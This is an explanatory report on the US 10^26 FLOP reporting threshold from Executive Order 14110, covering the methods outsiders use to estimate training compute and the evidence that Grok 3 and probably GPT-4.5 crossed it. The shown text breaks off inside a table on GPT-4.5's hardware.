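# Which AI models crossed the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold by 2025

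## What was the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold?

The 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold was a United States rule that required companies to report to the federal government on any general-purpose AI model they trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Joe Biden set the threshold in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the day he returned to office.

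On the public evidence, two models had probably crossed the threshold by early 2025: Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and GPT-4.5, from OpenAI. Both came out in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation. Developers seldom publish how much computation they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research institute Epoch AI keeps the main public database of these estimates. Grok 3 was the first model in it above 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The evidence for GPT-4.5 is less direct, and one Epoch AI table lists it below the threshold.

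### What the number counts

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Training a language model mostly means multiplying very large tables of these numbers, and the FLOP count is the total number of operations performed. 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

The threshold is the total number of operations used to train a model, however long the training takes. It is easily confused with a speed, because chips are usually rated in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A September 2024 ABC News explainer, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about a hundred billion H100s, the Nvidia chip behind most large US training runs of 2024. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares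 the operations in a training run to the distance a car has travelled, whatever its speed.

Training compute is the number of operations a developer uses to make a model. By convention, estimates usually cover only the final training run and leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts. The European Union's AI Act, which has its own threshold of 10^25, uses a broader count that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The 2023 order defined "integer operation" and "floating-point operation" but did not specify which stages of training to count.

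Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large, varied body of data, mostly text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and reasons, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until around September 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training.

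Training compute equals the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the number of seconds they ran and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of top speed that a run achieves, often 30 to 50 per cent. Chips never hold their top speed through a whole run because they wait for data and for one another, and some break.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a good worked example. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to a SemiAnalysis analysis cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, which can do about 9.9 x 10^14 operations a second. At full speed, those chips would have performed roughly 7 x 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, also based on hardware and training time, is 2.1 x 10^25, which implies utilisation of about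 30 per cent.

By the same calculation, reaching 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 2.9 million H100-days. That is about a month on 100,000 chips, or nearly four months on 25,000.

10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25 FLOP. The model figures below come from Epoch AI, and the GPT-3 row follows the rough scale in its *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024).

| Reference point | Operations | Share of the threshold |
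|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | of the order of 10^23 | well under 1% |
| EU AI Act line | 10^25 | 10% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 x 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 x 10^25 | 38% |
| The 2023 order's line | 10^26 | 100% |

### The wording of the order

In section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models".

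The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels). The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its public version had safeguards.

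A company planning a training run cannot know whether the model will be good at designing pathogens, but it does know how many chips it has booked and for how long. Section 4.2(b)(i) therefore temporarily applied the reporting duty to any model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The words "integer or" stopped developers from avoiding the threshold by doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. The same passage set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and the next passage set a separate one for computing clusters.

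The 10^26 threshold was provisional and applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. The order told the Secretary to set those conditions, and then "update as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce could have raised the threshold, lowered it or replaced it with a different kind of test. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when the order was revoked, so the provisional threshold applied throughout. Section 4.2(c) also used 10^26 as a provisional test for a planned requirement that US cloud companies report foreign customers' training runs.

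Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in March 2024 that anyone who trained a model above the American or the European threshold would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies" (Clark 2024, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*). That fairly describes the paperwork, but section 4.2 only required developers to report information. It gave no official the power to stop a training run or a release.

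### Why 10^26?

No official seems to have publicly explained the choice. The order gives no reason for the figure, and a commentary from the time, Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, called the threshold arbitrary.

Public accounts of the drafting only hint at where the 10^26 figure came from. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, said in December 2024 that the administration had tried to take "a light touch on AI", in a conversation that the think tank CSIS transcribed as *International AI Policy* (2024). A high threshold is consistent with that, but so are many other numbers. Senator Ted Cruz, in a hostile letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, cited reporting by Politico that staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had supplied substantial written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular.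 A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter demanded an account of RAND's role but contains nothing on the origin of the 10^26 figure.

The nearest thing to a stated reason for the threshold is second-hand. According to ABC News, people who had crafted such rules conceded that compute thresholds were an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the best current systems from a more powerful next generation. State senator Scott Wiener made a similar case for his California bill, SB 1047, which borrowed the number. He wrote that a 10^26 threshold was a clear way to exempt models that existing evidence showed could not cause critical harm. He was defending his own bill a year later, so this is weak evidence of the White House's reasons.

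There were already proposals, though, to regulate models trained with more compute than any deployed system. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* collects some that set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and others that set it at 10^27. A threshold of 10^26 suited that purpose, since it was about five times GPT-4's training compute. By Epoch AI's figures, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap was roughly one year of growth. As late as October 2024, Epoch AI believed that no model in its data had reached the threshold, and it expected the first to do so in 2024 or 2025.

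The drafters probably wanted a threshold that no model had crossed at the time of signing but that some would cross soon afterwards. This is an inference from the threshold's level, and it doesn't explain why they chose 10^26 over, say, 6 x 10^25. They may simply have preferred a round number.

Compute is a practical measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, others can check it afterwards, and a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms, which can't afford such runs. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told ABC News that the FLOP count was "sort of the best thing we have". Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, was more critical and found "no clear scientific support" for using it as a proxy for risk.

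### From signature to revocation

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting requirement. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The revocation had little to do with thresholds. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) rescinded a list of 78 orders and memoranda on subjects from climate policy to the order of succession at the Justice Department. The 2023 order is item (ggg) on that list, and the text contains no argument about AI or compute.

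Trump returned to the reporting of advanced models in a June 2026 order that does not use compute as a criterion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order calls for classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered", then asks developers to take part in a voluntary review.

### Two meanings of "frontier"

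People often describe the 2023 threshold as a rule for "frontier" models, a term whose two meanings diverged during the years this report covers.

The compute frontier consists of the models trained with the most compute at a given time. Epoch AI, for example, counts a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. The capability frontier consists of the models that perform best, regardless of training compute. The British government used this second sense at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, defining frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

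The executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model concerns capabilities, such as helping to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but a FLOP threshold measures only training compute. The threshold was a reasonable proxy for the definition as long as the most capable models were also the ones that used the most training compute. This was still true in October 2023, when GPT-4 led in both.

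According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even as the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 x 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold.

Much of the reason is post-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the reinforcement-learning methods that arrived in late 2024, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could perform as well overall. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the test. OpenAI appears to have taken this approach with GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, and very likely took less compute to train.

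## How can outsiders estimate a model's training compute, and what should be counted?

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its size and data, the chips that trained it, the cost of training, or its test scores. Each method depends on facts that the developer has published or leaked, and the estimates get rougher when fewer of those facts are available. The US government has also used such estimates. When BIS proposed its reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it claimed that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It based this claim on an Epoch AI dataset, which Rahman, Owen and You's *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024) describes.

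### Parameters multiplied by data

The usual formula for a language model's training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) processed in training. If the model goes through the same data twice, those tokens count twice.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2N operations, because the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the layers, calculating how to change each layer's parameters and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the prediction, so the backward pass adds about 4N.

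Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 x (4.05 x 10^11) x (1.56 x 10^13) = 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

That matches the total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, but the match is weak confirmation because Meta may well have used the same formula. Chip time gives a better check. Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. According to Meta's paper, each chip ran at about 400 trillion operations a second in the main 16,384-chip set-up. Multiplying the chip time by this speed gives 4.4 x 10^25 operations, about 17 per cent more than the paper's total.

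Part of the gap arises because the formula leaves out the operations a model uses to compare the tokens in a passage with one another. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for the same model include them and give a total of 2.17 x 10^16 operations for an 8,192-token sequence, or 4.1 x 10^25 over 15.6 trillion tokens. The rest may be chip time that produced nothing useful, since Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone.

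When a developer publishes N and D, the estimate is probably accurate to within 10 or 20 per cent. Epoch AI compared this method with the chip-time method on a few models where both were possible, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, includes Trinity Large in its table of open models, with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token, and 17 trillion training tokens. It puts the model's training compute at 1.3 x 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 x 10^25 FLOP, which is about 30 times too high and more than the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

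For closed models, outsiders usually know neither the parameter count (N) nor the number of training tokens (D), and they can't infer one from the other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter and the 8B version on nearly 1,900, because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheap to run. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

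### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

The second method is the hardware formula from the GPT-4 example above, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and utilisation. Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 implied utilisation of about 30 per cent. The programmer geohot (2023), in *A Really Big Computer*, started from the same 25,000 chips and about 90 days and got 3 x 10^25 FLOP, which requires utilisation of about 50 per cent. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, and nearly all of the difference comes from different guesses about how busy the chips were.

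The formula also gives an upper limit on GPT-4's training compute. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to *GPT-4 Predictions*. Even if every chip had run at that speed for 100 days, GPT-4 would have used only 6.7 x 10^25 FLOP. If the leaked chip count and dates are right, GPT-4 can't have crossed the 10^26 threshold, whatever the utilisation.

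Published utilisation figures range from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA in the examples Epoch AI collected. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming 30 per cent for a large language model when no better figure is available.

Outsiders can also get the peak speed wrong, because it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. NVIDIA rates the H100 twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so guessing the wrong format changes the compute estimate by a factor of two. For MedBERT, an older medical language model, the developers didn't report the format or whether they had used the chip's specialised circuits. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four.

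When the chip count and training duration are well established, the estimate is uncertain by about a factor of two. For closed models, they rarely are. Outsiders infer them from satellite images of data centres, executives' remarks and leaks, and a developer may have used only part of a cluster or used it only part of the time. The hardware method also requires a guess about utilisation, so Epoch AI prefers C = 6ND when it has the numbers for both methods.

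### Cost divided by the price of chip time

Sometimes the only public fact is what the training cost. Dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, and the hardware formula does the rest:

C = (cost / price per chip-hour) x 3,600 x peak speed x utilisation

Epoch AI assumes that renting an H100 in 2024 cost $1.50 to $3 an hour, and typically $2. At $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation, one dollar buys about 7 x 10^17 operations, so a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. The same run costs about $85 million at $1.50 an hour and 50 per cent utilisation, and about $280 million at $3 an hour and 30 per cent utilisation.

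Even vague remarks about training cost can be enough to estimate compute. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training used 3.4 x 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 x 10^25 to 1.0 x 10^26. The top of that range just reaches the threshold. Epoch AI used the same method for the French model Mistral Large, combining a known training cost with prices from the cloud provider Scaleway to get 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP.

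The Claude range spans a factor of nine, or about three either way, which is a fair guide to the method's error when the cost comes from a rough remark. A bigger danger is misunderstanding what the cost includes, since company spending also pays for data, experiments and other models. A *report on frontier model training* put GPT-4's total cost at half a billion dollars, partly because leaks suggested that OpenAI had spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022. Someone who mistook that total for the cost of the final run would calculate 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP at $2 per A100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, which is above the threshold and well above the ceiling set by GPT-4's chips.

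### Benchmark imputation

Outsiders don't know the size, chip count or cost of many closed models, but they have test scores. Models with more training compute tend to score higher, so benchmark imputation estimates a model's training compute from its scores.

Epoch AI does it as follows:

1. It collects scores on standard tests (benchmarks) for models whose training compute is known, along with scores for the models it wants to estimate.
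2. For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid curve to the known models. This is an S-shaped curve on which scores climb slowly at first, then quickly, then level off near the maximum.
3. It reads each unknown model's score back through the curve to find the compute that would normally produce it.
4. It takes the median of the results across all the benchmarks.

Developers get more from the same compute each year, so a curve fitted to old models would overestimate the compute used for new ones. To limit this, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family.

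Test scores follow training compute closely within one family of models. Meta used small training runs and its older Llama 2 models to predict how Llama 3.1 405B would do on a science test, and the prediction was only slightly too low. Differences in data and training methods make the relationship less clear across developers.

Epoch AI measured the blur with leave-one-out tests. It removed a model of known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated the missing model from its scores. It also removed the whole Llama 3 family at once. These are the results, with the ratio worked out from them:

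| Removed | Model estimated | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate / truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 x 10^24 | 4.6 x 10^24 | 4.6 |
| One model | Qwen-2 | 3.0 x 10^24 | 3.4 x 10^24 | 1.1 |
| One model | Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 x 10^24 | 1.5 x 10^25 | 1.9 |
| One model | Llama 3 405B | 3.8 x 10^25 | 2.6 x 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family | 8B | 7.2 x 10^23 | 3.5 x 10^23 | 0.5 |
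| Llama 3 family | 70B | 6.3 x 10^24 | 2.0 x 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family | 405B | 3.8 x 10^25 | 4.6 x 10^25 | 1.2 |

The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates were too high. The estimate for the 405B model ranged from 2.6 x 10^25 to 4.6 x 10^25 depending on which other models were used to fit the curves.

An error of a factor of five would move an estimate of 2 x 10^25 to the threshold. With this method alone, it is therefore hard to rule out a crossing for a model such as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 x 10^25. The tests also included no model above 3.8 x 10^25, so they don't show how well imputation works near 10^26. It is likely to do worse there, because the curves are based on few models with known compute at that scale, and where a curve levels off, a point or two on a benchmark can correspond to a large difference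 in compute. One Epoch AI table puts GPT-4.5 below the threshold, at 6.4 x 10^25, but that figure is imputed.

Imputation fails for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, an early example from late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of a reasoning model's score comes from the computation it does while answering, which isn't training compute. Some comes from reinforcement learning, which for a time raised scores with far less compute than extra pretraining needed. The curves come from models without these advantages, so using them would attribute the whole score to training compute and give an estimate that is much too high. If the new methods saved a factor of ten in pretraining compute, as Epoch AI roughly estimated, the estimate could be about ten times too high.

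Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that each was probably built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that OpenAI and Google had enough chips for training on that scale. This supports a claim that the three models passed 10^25 FLOP, but it is weak evidence on whether they passed 10^26.

Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them by users' preferences instead. Its 80 per cent range for the training compute of Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video generator, runs from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

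### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each entry in its main database one of three labels, depending on how much it had to assume. Each label represents a 90 per cent interval around the estimate. The last two columns show those intervals applied to the 10^26 threshold.

| Label | Typical evidence | Interval | Clearly below 10^26 if under | Clearly above 10^26 if over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
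| Confident | Reported figures, or hardware details with only utilisation assumed | Factor of 3 | 3.3 x 10^25 | 3 x 10^26 |
| Likely | Some important details are ambiguous | Factor of 10 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | Plausible ranges for chips and time that nobody has reported | Factor of 31 | 3.2 x 10^24 | 3.1 x 10^27 |

Epoch AI's confidence labels are coarse, so the underlying evidence is a better guide for a model near the threshold. A reported figure counts as Confident, a label that allows for an error of a factor of three. An error that large could put Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold, but Meta's published numbers leave no real doubt that it fell short. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate because its chip count and training duration came second-hand. Taken literally, that label allows GPT-4 anything up to 6.5 x 10^26 FLOP, about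 ten times the upper limit from the leaked hardware figures. Each label also covers parameters and dataset size, and it reflects whichever of the three figures is least certain.

Epoch AI uses another set of labels in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP: high-precision, low-precision and speculative. GPT-4 is low-precision there.

### What should count towards the total?

Even a perfect estimate covers some particular stretch of work, and the 2023 order didn't specify which work counted. BIS went further in its proposed rule. Epoch AI has its own conventions, which it designed for research. The three compare like this:

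| Question | The 2023 order | BIS's proposed rule | Epoch AI's usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to exceed 10^26? | A model's training | A training run | Not a legal test; it estimates each model |
| Experiments and failed runs | Not addressed | Only a run that exceeds 10^26 by itself | Left out |
| Post-training | Not addressed | Counts as training | Counts in principle; fine-tuning has its own column |
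| Synthetic data from another model | Not addressed | Not addressed | An open question |
| New version of an existing model | Not addressed | Only if the new run exceeds 10^26 | Total includes the base; no separate place in the list above 10^25 |
| 8-bit operations | Count in full | Count in full | Count in full |

**Experiments and failed runs.** Developers train many trial models before the one they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. At $3 an H100-hour and 30 per cent utilisation, the final runs of models from that period would together have cost less than half of this, even at the top of Epoch AI's ranges. Counting everything would therefore raise the totals a great deal, but outsiders could not tell which experiments belonged to which model. In its guide, Epoch AI recommends leaving experiments and failed runs out,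 partly because developers seldom report them.

The natural reading of the 2023 order is that operations spent on a discarded trial model don't count toward the released model's training compute. BIS proposed to require notice of "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". A developer would have had to notify BIS of a failed run of 2 x 10^26 operations even if it discarded the model, but not of a hundred experiments of 10^25 each.

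Outsiders would probably miss a failed training run. Rahman and colleagues point out that developers may keep large models secret and that outsiders don't know how many. Epoch AI's counts also depend on models being notable and publicly documented. An outside list of models that crossed the threshold therefore includes only known models, and BIS could in principle have received reports on others.

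**Post-training.** In the Federal Register, BIS defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, so post-training clearly counts. It is less clear whether BIS would have added post-training compute to pretraining compute. The definition treats "training" and "training run" as the same thing, so the two stages could count as separate runs, neither of which exceeds 10^26 FLOP even if their total does. Adding them seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but BIS never finalized the text.

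Counting post-training compute made little difference when it was about 1 per cent of pretraining compute. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumes post-training used between 1 and 30 per cent as much compute as the base model. At 30 per cent, a model with 7.7 x 10^25 FLOP of pretraining reaches the 10^26 threshold.

Compute for reinforcement learning is also hard to count. The model first generates attempts, at about 2N operations per token, and then trains on them, at about 6N. If it generates many attempts and trains on only a few, generation can use more compute than training. BIS's phrase "any process" seems broad enough to cover both, but an outsider who applied 6ND to the training tokens would leave out generation.

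Epoch AI doesn't always count post-training compute the same way either. Its database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column when the developer describes it as fine-tuning or when it is clearly a distinct phase. But when Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.5, it included post-training in both totals.

A large model can generate synthetic training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger model.

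Whether to count a larger model's compute matters a lot for small models trained with its help. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller Llama models during post-training. The 8B model's own pretraining took about 7 x 10^23 FLOP, and adding the 405B model's training would multiply that by more than 50. Adding only the compute used to generate the data would change the total far less. By the 2N rule, generating a trillion tokens with the 405B model would take about 8 x 10^23 FLOP.

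Counting the larger model's training looks hard to justify for reporting purposes. The developer would already have to report the larger model if it crossed the threshold, and the same operations would be counted again for every small model that learned from it. One argument for counting it is that some of the larger model's abilities pass to the smaller one. BIS's proposed definition concerns a process by which a model learns, so it probably excludes both the larger model's training and its writing of training text for the smaller one. The question doesn't arise for every model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

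**New versions of an existing model.** Developers often release several products from one pretrained base. Epoch AI includes the base when it estimates a model's compute, but it doesn't list the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B separately among models above 10^25 FLOP. It says this follows discussions of the EU's AI Act, in which a fine-tuned version would need separate regulation only if it significantly changed the risk.

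The 2023 order applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. If compute is counted cumulatively, that would cover every fine-tuned version of a base model above the threshold, including one that took a few hours to make. BIS's proposed wording avoids this by counting each training run separately, but it would miss some models whose total compute exceeds the threshold. A developer could train a model with 6 x 10^25 FLOP, release it, and later continue training it with another 6 x 10^25. The final model would have used 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP, but neither run would have exceeded the threshold.

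An operation on 8-bit numbers is less precise than one on 16-bit numbers, but both count as one operation. The 2023 order didn't adjust for precision, and Epoch AI doesn't either. Changing the precision affects the time and money needed, but not the total for a given model and dataset, since 6ND contains no term for precision. At the same utilisation, an H100 cluster working in 8-bit would reach 10^26 FLOP in half the time it would take in 16-bit, using about 1.5 million H100-days instead of 2.9 million.

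Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single step. Some software counts this as one operation, which would halve the total. BIS specified in a Federal Register note that the step counts as two operations, and Epoch AI counts it the same way.

Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them in the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises training compute from 6ND to about 8ND. The order's plain wording seems to include these extra operations, but the standard estimate leaves them out. Meta avoided this recalculation in the main part of Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining.

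### An invented example

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That takes 6 x (5 x 10^11) x (3 x 10^13), or 9.0 x 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning then takes another 1.4 x 10^25.

Pretraining alone puts the model 10 per cent below the threshold, but adding post-training brings the total to 1.04 x 10^26 FLOP, which is above it. Under BIS's proposed definition, the model crosses the threshold only if the two stages count as one training run.

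A few months later, the developer updates the finished model with another 5 x 10^24 FLOP and gives it a new name. A cumulative count now puts two models above 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI's practice of not listing variants separately gives at most one. If each stage counts as a separate run, no model is above the threshold.

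## Did GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 cross the threshold, and when?

Grok 3 almost certainly took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and GPT-4.5 probably did too. Both runs seem to have passed that total between June and December 2024, while the 2023 order was still in force. The evidence comes mostly from xAI's statements for Grok 3 and mostly from what outsiders know about the computers OpenAI used for GPT-4.5.

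### Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 without giving a FLOP count, as *Grok 3 Scales Up* noted at the time. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 x 10^26, more than four times the threshold.

*Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, gives the basis for that figure. Epoch AI combined the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s with xAI's statements that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 took around 15 times as much as Grok 2. The table lists Grok 2 at 2.96 x 10^25 FLOP. Fifteen times that is 4.4 x 10^26, close to the final estimate.

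The table labels the Grok 3 estimate Confident, so the true figure could be as low as 1.5 x 10^26, still above the threshold. That label may overstate how certain the estimate is. When Epoch AI later used details about Grok 3 to estimate the resources behind its successor, Grok 4, it warned that xAI's public statements were "often vague".

### Is "ten times Grok 2" good evidence?

xAI's multiples varied. In January 2025 Musk posted that pretraining was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", according to Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. That gives 3.0 x 10^26 FLOP. At the launch in February, xAI's researchers said 10 to 15 times, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reported, which gives 3.0 to 4.4 x 10^26. Two days later, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) claimed ten times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art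 models". If xAI meant GPT-4, that comes to 2.1 x 10^26, and if it meant something the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 x 10^26.

All of these figures are above the threshold. xAI didn't explain why they differ. Musk's figure was for pretraining, and the higher one might include reinforcement learning, which xAI claimed to have done on an unprecedented scale.

The comparison with Grok 2 is partly circular, though, because Epoch AI estimated Grok 2's compute from xAI's comparisons with GPT-4 and Grok 3. The only part that doesn't depend on Grok 3 is xAI's claim that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 x 10^24 to 4.4 x 10^25 FLOP, and ten times the bottom of that range is 8.2 x 10^25, which is under the threshold. Grok 3 would fall below the threshold only if GPT-4 was at the very bottom of its range, Grok 2 took barely more compute than GPT-4,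 and xAI's lowest multiple was correct.

Grok 2's hardware provides a separate check on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. In Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3*, a rather dramatised account of the launch, an xAI engineer recalls that the company could barely keep 8,000 chips running at once for Grok 2. Musk put the effective number at about 6,500. At 40 per cent utilisation, 8,000 H100s would take 108 days to reach Epoch's figure, and 6,500 would take 133. Either is plausible for a model released in August 2024. If Grok 3 used ten times as much compute as Grok 2, it would miss the threshold only if Grok 2 used less than 10^25 FLOP, meaning less than 37 days of training on 8,000 chips.

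xAI's researchers may have been comparing the sizes of the two clusters, not the total operations, when they said "10 to 15 times". A cluster of 100,000 chips is 12.5 times as big as one of 8,000, which is the midpoint of that range. If they were comparing clusters, calculating the total from the multiple also requires knowing how long each run lasted.

### Chips and days for Grok 3

The hardware formula avoids this problem because it does not use a figure for Grok 2. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s pass 10^26 operations after 29 days and reach about 3.1 x 10^26 in 90 days.

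Grok 3's pretraining probably lasted longer than 90 days. xAI finished it in early January 2025, according to the news site Teslarati, but the start date is less clear. On 22 July 2024 Musk posted that training had begun that morning on xAI's new Memphis cluster, later called Colossus, and that he expected it to produce the world's most powerful AI by December. On 21 September he posted that Grok 3 was in training. The run therefore began by 21 September, and possibly two months earlier, so it lasted roughly 105 to 165 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips would have done 3.6 to 5.6 x 10^26 operations in that time. Epoch AI's estimate is near the middle of that range.

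Musk's July post doesn't prove that all 100,000 chips were working by then. A cluster can be "online" while most of its chips still lack power or cooling, and SiliconANGLE dates the launch of Colossus to September. But over 105 days, an average of 28,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, or 37,000 at 30 per cent, would have been enough for Grok 3 to reach 10^26 FLOP. To stay below that, xAI would have had to leave well over half the cluster idle, or use it for something else, all autumn.

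xAI also doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips, which Teslarati reports took 92 days. If some of the new chips joined the run before January, the total would be higher. In February xAI described the 200,000-chip cluster as something it was preparing to use for larger models, which suggests that Grok 3 relied mainly on the first 100,000.

Epoch AI's figure might be too high, judging by a later remark by Musk. In November 2025 he told the investor Ron Baron that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Musk didn't say how many of them are active for each token. If a quarter were active, pretraining would pass the threshold at about 22 trillion tokens, not far above the 15.6 trillion Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Reaching 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP would take about 100 trillion tokens, which is a lot even if some of the text were repeated. So a total of 2 or 3 x 10^26 seems quite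 possible, but one below 10^26 would be hard to reconcile with the size of the cluster.

### Why Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 disagree

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts it at 6.4 x 10^25, with a low-precision label. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gave no FLOP figure, but estimated that OpenAI had trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Applying the hardware formula to the ends of those ranges gives:

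| Chips and duration | Total at 30% utilisation | Total at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 for 90 days | 9.2 x 10^25 | 1.2 x 10^26 |
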